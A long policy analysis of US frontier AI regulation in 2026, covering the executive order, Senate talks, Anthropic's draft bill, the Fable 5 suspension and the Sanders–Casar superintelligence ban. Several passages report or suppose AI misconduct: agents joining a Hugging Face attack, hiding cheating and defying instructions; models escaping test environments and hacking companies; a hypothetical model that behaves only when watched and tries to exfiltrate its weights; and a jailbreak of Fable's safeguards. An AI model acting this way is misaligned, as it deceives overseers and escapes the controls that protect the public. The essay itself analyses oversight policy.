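Even without a statute, the administration already had a system for examining models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department's AI testing center evaluate unreleased models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed by May 2026. The White House considered an executive order on reviews that month but postponed it, according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026).

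In early June, Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit frontier models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The order also directs the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments to develop a classified process for measuring what the models can do. The NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency carry out much of that work.

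Compliance with the order is formally voluntary, but companies had reason to cooperate. The same month, the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. When the Commerce Department lifted the block at the end of June, it reserved the right to reconsider.

An executive order can take effect much faster than a bill, and officials can change the tests without asking Congress. But this one gives companies no formal way to contest a bad decision, and the next president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's. The public also cannot judge the standards. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of July the White House had shared a draft with the leading AI companies but had not published it. The order deals with models approaching release, so it would not necessarily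 have led to a review of the OpenAI prototype that escaped from an internal test in July. Amodei responded to the order by proposing that outside testing be mandatory.

### The Democrats outside the talks

Warner put forward a second bill in September, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey as his partners. The bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and make companies share new models with the government before releasing them to the public, according to Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*.

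The Democratic bill relies less on a company's judgment than the duty that Thune's group discussed does. Under that duty, a developer would decide which precautions were reasonable, and the government could then challenge its choice. The Democratic bill would require the developer to hand over the model however careful it believed it had been. The three Democrats tried to force a Senate vote but failed. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

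Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had given the negotiators her views but was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch law and would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard. On the Senate floor, she called for strong standards and independent testing. According to Crowell & Moring, her framework would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including loss of control over AI agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. The duty of care badly needs early evidence about which precautions work, and these reports could give the government some.

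Her objection to preemption was strong in this case. If the federal bill replaced requirements such as California's deadline for reporting incidents with only a duty to be reasonable, companies might have fewer definite obligations than before.

### From a standstill to the next Congress

The optimism of September 10 lasted about a day. On September 11, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Cantwell had posted her concerns on X. Thune still insisted on September 14 that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. The next day his deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, told reporters that he did not expect the matter to reach a vote, Roll Call reports.

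By September 29, the day of the White House accord, Cruz and Klobuchar had acknowledged that their committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement, any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In November, he told the Associated Press that he hoped Republicans and Democrats would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

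Senators had not decided by early December whether a federal law should override state rules, or whether a new committee should take over AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed such a committee, but Cruz says that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense". Cantwell is in line to become chair of the Commerce Committee in January, and would lead its work on AI if the committee keeps the subject. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republican votes to end debate on any bill she sends to the floor.

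## Anthropic's draft bill and the judge's role in stopping a model

The Senate negotiators left open who could block a model, but Anthropic's draft bill gave that power only to a federal judge. The company had been circulating the confidential text in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026.

Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators, who would have to register with Commerce but would not need a license, would periodically examine each company. The company could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an evaluator that found an imminent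 risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

### What it would take to stop a model

The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the usual threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated research that makes one of those three dangers worse. Chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers, are not on the list.

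Commerce would have to ask the federal district court in Washington for an order. It would need to make a detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and explain why a milder measure would not work. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

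Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A list of factors that covers only the drawbacks of an order to stop it would favor the developer when the evidence was close, although a judge could hardly ignore the harm, since it would be the reason for the case.

No other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. States could not do so because of catastrophic risk either, and they would lose their rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so strengthening the rules would take another act of Congress.

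Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that the company took the threshold directly from California law. California uses the threshold mainly to define the risks a company must plan for and disclose, while Anthropic's draft would also use it to limit when the government may stop a model. Even if the threshold works for disclosure, it may be too high for stopping a model in an emergency.

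### How the draft differs from the June framework

A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) had published in June. The framework left enforcement more open than the bill did. It suggested that an agency might fine a developer, forbid it to deploy more models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. It also offered several ways to prevent abuse of those powers. One was to make the agency go to court, perhaps letting it act provisionally if a catastrophe was imminent. The provisional measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

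The draft kept the court's role. It would not let the Commerce Department halt a model on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies stopping a model | "Significant" risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
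| Who could stop it | An agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chose | A federal judge in Washington |
| Evaluators | Licensing, ratings and random assignment suggested | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Condition for overriding state safety laws | A federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | None; the bill itself would override them |

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed Anthropic's own condition for overriding state laws. He was right about the power to stop a model and the standards for evaluators, which are both weaker in the draft than the strongest options in the framework.

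The draft is stronger in two other respects. A judge could halt a model's internal use as well as its release, and a developer would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. This reporting rule would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which the framework might not have covered because it defined a reportable loss of control as narrowly as the state laws do.

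### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An official had recently shut down Anthropic products. On June 9 the company released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefense.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone.

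Commerce sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the provision as 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter did not go through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

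Lawyers disagreed about whether export law extended this far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful. A model's answer is clearly released to the user who receives it, but the letter controlled the models themselves, and the user does not get a copy of the model.

The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including older and smaller ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also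 blocks harmless requests more often.

On June 26 officials let some American organizations use Mythos again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and the public could use Fable again the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

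If Anthropic's account is right, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people for more than two weeks because of a capability that other models also had. But the account comes from the company, and officials did not publish the letter or their evidence. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. A court hearing would have forced the government to state its reasons, whichever side was right.

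Anthropic had another reason to prefer judges. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation usually reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label, although an appeals court refused to pause it in a separate case, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

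Yet the draft bill might not have prevented the June suspension. Cimino said the court procedure would not replace export controls, and the bar on other agencies would not cover the export bureau, which is part of Commerce. Lutnick could therefore have sent the same letter. Officials would need to go to a judge if they cited a catastrophic risk but not if they cited foreign access, which would encourage them to use export law even where it fits badly.

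### Who bears the risk of a mistake

A model that keeps running while a judge considers the evidence could harm the public. If an official can stop it before the judge rules, the developer and its customers may lose the use of a safe model.

Suppose a 20-day suspension would cost a company and its users $1 billion, and the disaster that officials fear would cost $500 billion. Suspending the model first is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster during those 20 days by more than 1 in 500. A judge who had to find the disaster imminent would probably demand a much higher probability. But a hostile official could claim a 1 in 500 chance for almost any frontier model, and the company would have no way to disprove it.

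Mowshowitz wants the government to take a model down before hearing the company's objections, with a formal process that lets the company challenge the order quickly afterward. Cimino compared Anthropic's approach to the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer first, which is close to what he wants for AI.

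A judge can quickly approve an order to stop a model on preliminary evidence if the law permits it. Anthropic's draft bill would make that difficult by requiring a detailed case and proof that nothing milder would work. The provisional measure in Anthropic's June framework is a better compromise. Commerce could stop a model for a few days, and the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. The FRONTIER Act also lets an official act first, but a company might have to wait weeks to challenge the evidence in court.

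The threat of even a short suspension could put strong pressure on a company about to launch a product. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the administration's voluntary reviews. Prompt access to a judge would reduce that pressure but not remove it.

### Proving that a danger is imminent

The word "imminent" works badly for a model whose danger becomes visible only after it escapes. For example, a company might use a new model only for its own research. An evaluator finds that the model behaves well when it seems to recognize a test, but in a few trials where it doesn't seem to, it tries to copy its weights to an outside computer. The evaluator believes it could eventually succeed but cannot tell when, if ever, that would happen.

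Commerce would probably lose. A judge might agree that an escape was foreseeable, but Commerce would find it much harder to prove that the escape was imminent, and would also have to connect it to harm above the threshold. The company would reply that the model had hurt nobody, that its monitors had caught every attempt, and that an order would stop valuable research.

The case might never reach court. The evaluator would have to alert Commerce within 72 hours only if it considered the risk imminent, and this evaluator is unsure whether it is. The company also chose the evaluator, which Mowshowitz says would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory.

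If the model escaped and started attacking hospitals, the danger would clearly be imminent, but neither a court order nor a kill switch would stop the escaped copy. The government could prove its case only after an order had lost most of its value. Hoefer similarly argues that when dangerous abilities spread from one model to others, waiting for proof "may mean acting too late to matter".

The framework's word, "significant", would suit this case better because it concerns the size of the risk, not its timing. Congress could also define a danger as imminent when the last good chance to prevent it is about to pass. For the research model, that might be just before the company connects it to the internet. Either definition could apply to many frontier models, so officials could abuse it. But the draft already has a judge to guard against abuse, so it has less need for a narrow trigger.

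### The critics and the company's reply

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad" in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in an earlier post. Mowshowitz also found the bill unacceptable. He thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. He also doubted that the bill would make people safer than no federal law would.

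The answer depends partly on how much the states would otherwise do. The draft would create federal duties but end the states' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk. States have begun to seek such restrictions. Eight states suing OpenAI want a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other leading developers had. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but said limiting those powers could make sense if one did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. He liked the provisions for continuing audits and access to information. The lack of licensing bothered him more, because he thought auditors would compete to be lenient.

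In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance, but by October critics were accusing it of wanting weak rules. A developer can contribute useful knowledge to a bill, such as what an evaluator needs to see, and even ARI praised that part of the draft. But a developer also has a strong interest in which mistakes the law prevents, and Anthropic had just been hurt by a shutdown.

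Cimino replied on October 18 that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would rewrite the preemption language, which it admitted was "not precise enough". The new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold, and that the company was working on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators and ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones.

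He promised only more discussion of the judge's role. He defended having courts "apply a meaningful standard" but accepted that the standard could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. On November 5, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

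## The bill to ban artificial superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it illegal to build the most powerful kind of AI, and would halt work on less powerful systems until a new federal department had written rules for them. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would let a developer build any model unless a judge intervened. The act's sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

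The best date for the bill's introduction is September 23, 2026, though it rests on the sponsors' word and a law firm's summary, not on a congressional record. The sponsors' release from that day, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says they introduced the bill "today". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it that afternoon as "as-yet unnumbered", and in November Crowell & Moring listed it as introduced in both chambers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both give September 3, but the sponsors only announced the bill that day. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders'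 office, calls it "forthcoming".

### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The ban covers development as well as deployment, so a company could not build a superintelligence even for its own use. The September 23 release defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Either condition is enough, whereas the definition in S. 2938, the 2025 testing bill, requires three characteristics at once.

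The sponsors had narrowed their definition in less than three weeks. On September 3, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. That wording could have made it illegal for a machine even to match human performance.

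The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the usual threshold, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A data center performing 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^25 in about 28 hours. The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports.

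The department would have cabinet rank and a board of scientists to advise it. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A system able to disempower humanity might be able to prevent its own destruction, so the ban would need to stop anyone from finishing one.

People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum under Romney's bill or the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and permanently ends its business.

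In March, Sanders had proposed another open-ended pause, in a bill that would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Congress, 2026). Such a pause gives the industry a reason to want a regulator quickly, whereas under the FRONTIER Act, companies could carry on much as before if the new office never got enough staff. But opponents of AI could also prolong an open-ended pause by denying the department money or blocking its nominees. A president who wanted to end the pause could quickly appoint officials who would write weak rules.

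### Two models and one definition

A model that cannot run code or use the internet could still read the results of AI experiments and suggest better ones, so that a research team makes a year's progress in four months. It would not be a superintelligence under the September 23 definition, because it beats people in only one field and cannot carry out a plan to overthrow anyone. Yet the team could use it to reach superintelligence three times as fast. The pause would stop the team from training a successor above the threshold, but only until the department had its rules in place.

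Crowell & Moring gives a different definition that includes the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. The firm may have confused the definition with a separate list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with those characteristics, which include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for.

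The bill's scope depends on whether the characteristics it lists trigger a ban or only closer supervision. Many ordinary chatbots can produce a convincing lie, so a ban on every system able to deceive people would cover far more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is a fair description if the characteristics only prompt closer supervision.

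The release also does not specify which humans a system must outperform or how to count domains. If the department listed 20 domains, a model might beat leading experts in two of them, mathematics and cybersecurity, and the average adult in 15. It would be legal by a wide margin if compared with experts, but the people who built it could go to prison if it were compared with average adults.

The model's hacking skill might also meet the other condition if officials believed it could bring down the government, but nobody can safely test whether it could. Even if the model were legal, the department could require its developer to remove the ability to conduct unauthorized cyberattacks. That would be difficult to do without also weakening the model's ability to help with defense, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

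Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition. Forkast likewise reports that experts cannot agree on one. The lack of a definition matters more in a criminal law than in a testing program, because courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The department could give developers fair notice by publishing its list of domains and its tests before anyone faced prosecution, but the list might still miss a model that was poor at most human tasks and extremely dangerous at a few.

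### The argument for a ban

The case for the bill has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence could end human life.
2. Nobody can reliably control it.
3. Humanity could not undo the mistake.
4. Nobody should therefore build it until someone has shown how to control it.

Supporters disagree on how likely extinction is. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

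The argument for a ban can hold even if people disagree widely about the chance of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers how governments should respond if that chance is "only" 10 percent. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance means 800 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1 percent chance means eight million. But the same calculation would justify banning almost anything if someone made up a small chance that it would cause extinction. Supporters still need a reason to take the chance seriously, and their best evidence is the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence.

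More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. MeriTalk also lists three incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into the real systems of other organizations. In a fourth incident, a Meta model hacked a company after a configuration error gave it internet access.

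Developers who cannot keep today's models inside a test have given no evidence that they could contain systems more capable than the people supervising them. Skeptics may be right that these tests were badly run and that better security would have prevented the incidents, but that applies only to the models involved. Raus would rather enforce existing laws against hacking and fraud, but those laws, like lawsuits, mostly take effect after the harm.

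A good objection to the bill is that delay, like extinction, does permanent harm. Daniel Castro (2026), president of the technology policy think tank ITIF, says more capable AI could accelerate medical breakthroughs, improve productivity and lower families' costs. If a ban delayed a cure by ten years, the cure would come too late for the patients who died in those years. Supporters can reply that a ban that goes too far can be repealed. They can add that many of the benefits may not require superintelligence, because a system that surpassed every chemist only at designing drugs would be legal under the September 23 definition, unless it could destroy or disempower humanity. However, the pause could apply to that system if its training crossed the compute threshold, so ITIF's objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban.

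The bill also goes further than the argument for it by making the ban permanent. The argument supports a ban only until someone has shown how to control superintelligence. Gary Marcus, who asked senators for an AI agency in 2023 and still wants one, opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone but thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The 2025 proposal for an international agreement would also postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until safeguards exist.

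Congress could repeal a permanent ban if researchers solved the problem. A ban that specified the proof needed to lift it would fit the argument better, but it would be hard to write. Researchers would have to demonstrate control using weaker systems, and their methods might fail on the stronger one. Companies would also press officials to declare the standard met.

### China and secret training

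Raus expects China to ignore any such rule and companies like DeepSeek to keep improving their models, which would leave the United States weaker at cyberdefense. Sanders answers, according to the Los Angeles Times, that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make it U.S. policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

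The strength of the China objection depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. If nobody could, the country that built it first would die with everyone else. If the winner probably could, losing the race might mean living under a rival's power. In either case, a ban in the United States alone would delay superintelligence, but at most until other countries caught up. Trump told the United Nations that America was leading China "by a lot". If he was right, the United States had more time to pause than his policy allowed.

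The nuclear comparison supports Sanders only in part. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty eliminated one class of missiles and let inspectors confirm it, but both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would require each side to give up the technology entirely. Inspectors would also find it harder to recognize a forbidden training run than a missile, because the same computers can train a legal model. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a more modest start.

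Secret training could also happen in the United States. A thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would reach the pause threshold in about 290 days and would be much easier to hide than a giant data center. The threat of prison would help prevent this, because a training run usually involves many people and any of them might report it. Sanders's release calls for the department to monitor frontier systems but does not propose a domestic register of chips. Romney's bill has reporting rules for chip sellers and data centers that would fill some of that gap.

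### AI that builds its successors

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, which he considers critical. The article describes this process as happening "without human input".

The worry is partly that successors could arrive too quickly for even a well-run regulator to keep up. If the first took six months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, the fourth would arrive after a little more than 11 months. Building the third would take about six weeks, half the 90 days that Romney's bill allowed for reviewing a single model. Nobody knows whether progress would compound like this, since experiments and new hardware also take time.

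Khanna, a cosponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill according to Crowell & Moring, plans a separate Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees of AI companies could face criminal penalties for deploying unauthorized systems or disabling safeguards. The act would also create an offense of "crimes against humanity" for deploying a model that destroys civilian populations.

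AI Under Control, a framework from Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, builds on the Sanders–Casar bill. It would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, set up an independent safety agency and require companies to report breaches. Banning recursive self-improvement could cover the research model that falls outside the definition of superintelligence. Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would instead allow recursive self-improvement with disclosure and audits.

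The hard part is deciding how much human involvement makes the process acceptable. A ban on systems that improve themselves "without human input" might not apply if an AI system wrote the code, chose the data and designed the tests for its successor while an employee clicked "approve" at each step without understanding the work. Khanna's wording, as the law firm describes it, could cover too much because it depends on what a model is capable of. A company could break the law by using a very good programming model for ordinary software. Congress could instead regulate the training run, for example by requiring people who understood the changes to approve them and outside testers to examine the new model before it helped build another.

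### Who wants a freeze

The sponsors want Democrats to make the bill a priority in the next Congress. Its backers include employees of leading AI companies, but some groups worried about superintelligence have withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that a "more measured approach is necessary".

The campaign extends beyond Congress. Raus reports that Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, proposed similar legislation with support from the nonprofit ControlAI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on their own bans. Representative-elect William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, also called for a pause on AI development during an election campaign centered on opposing a local data center.

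Some Republicans share the concern, but none in Congress has visibly supported this bill. Sanders attended a September conference on AI with Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser. Sanders and Bannon also both oppose data centers. Crowell & Moring lists bans on superintelligence among the ideas attracting bipartisan interest, but the members of Congress it names as backing this bill are Sanders, Casar and Khanna.

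Some conservatives take the risks seriously but still oppose the bill. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, for example, objects to giving a cabinet department so much power over the technology and warns that politics would influence its decisions. Trump rejects the goal of banning superintelligence. He told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

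## The costs of regulating too much and too little

The Sanders–Casar bill would give up or delay many uses of AI to prevent a disaster that might never happen. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have avoided restricting those uses, but at a greater risk of disaster. The table compares both with seven other proposals.

| Proposal | What it regulates | What triggers action | Who decides | Before or after release | Internal use | State law |
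|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney group's bill (2024) | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or suited to weapons work | Notice of a planned release | Commerce office, then the Secretary on appeal | Before | No | No override announced |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (2025) | Models above 10^26 operations | Failure to take part in government tests | Energy Department | Before | Only if officials ask | No override announced |
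| Moratorium (2025) | State governments | Enforcement of a state AI law | Congress | Neither | No | Blocked for ten years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger developers | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, then a court | Mostly after | Yes | Overrides new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Systems above cost and revenue thresholds | A listed incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown | Homeland Security Secretary | After an incident | Probably | No override announced |
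| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | Agents that can hack | Hacking damage | Courts | Mostly after harm | Probably | No override announced |
| Senate duty of care (2026 talks) | The most advanced models | Lack of reasonable precautions | Commerce Secretary, then a court | Either | Not settled | Would block state rules on some risks |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Frontier developers | Foreseeable and imminent risk | A federal judge | Either | Yes | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
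| Sanders–Casar ban (2026) | Superintelligence, and models from 10^25 operations during a pause | Development itself | A new federal department | Before | Yes | No override announced |

The two testing bills would apply before a model's release but largely leave out internal use. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft cover internal use, but they let the government stop a model only when the danger is imminent. Only the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly provide for early action on both releases and internal use.

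This gap grows as companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. In a letter to the British prime minister published on November 30, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Inc. Russia reports that governments could therefore be late to learn what AI can do.

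### The break-even point

A rule is worth having if it passes this test:

*fall in the probability of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the rule*

In an example with invented figures, a rule costs $50 billion in fees, delays and lost products, and the disaster it guards against would cost $10 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.5 percentage points, because 0.5% of $10 trillion is $50 billion.

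A rule that halves the risk can pass or fail this test, depending on how large the risk was to begin with. Cutting the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent would save an expected $100 billion, twice the rule's cost. Cutting it from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent would save only $10 billion, a fifth of the cost. So two people who agree that audits halve the risk could still disagree about whether to require them.

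At $13 million per life, the extinction of eight billion people would be a loss of $104 quadrillion, so a $50 billion rule would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2 million. Using a value of $10 million per life changes the conclusion little, since the break-even point is then 1 in 1.6 million. Even if Congress counted only the 340 million or so people in the United States, at $13 million each, the break-even point would be about 1 in 88,000.

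Rules can also raise the risk, for example by moving training to a country with weaker safeguards or by making companies afraid to report accidents. Raising the risk of extinction by 1 in 2 million would do as much expected harm as the rule's entire cost. Whether a rule raises or lowers that risk therefore matters much more than whether it costs $50 billion or $100 billion.

### Two verifiers and one model

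The FRONTIER Act's standard for verifiers is a related test, because it weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk.

If a model's benefits were $200 billion, an illustrative figure, the acceptable chance of a $10 trillion disaster would be anything below 2 percent, and the acceptable chance of extinction would be anything below 1 in 520,000. A verifier who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 would calculate an expected loss of $10.4 trillion, 52 times the benefits, and the safeguards would fail the test. A verifier who put it at 1 in 10 million would calculate an expected loss of $10.4 billion, and the safeguards would pass easily.

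No test could show which verifier was right. By a statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 30 million trials without an event to show with 95 percent confidence that the event happens less than once in 10 million trials. Extinction can't be tested even once. The verifiers would have to judge how a disaster might unfold, and the bill would attach a precise legal result to that judgment.

Public estimates differ even more widely. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the U.S. government's AI testing center, puts the chance of an AI takeover as high as 50 percent without significant extra precautions (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Trump calls the danger a hoax. A verifier couldn't simply apply Christiano's figure to one model, because it covers the whole industry and a takeover might not kill everyone. Requiring verifiers to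 publish their own probabilities and reasons would at least show where they disagreed.

### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Governments can also control how quickly a technology spreads, rather than simply allowing or forbidding it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), models this choice of speed. In the model, a new technology makes each industry that adopts it more productive, but it may cause a disaster, after which some industries would be unable to return to the old technology. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it look less likely.

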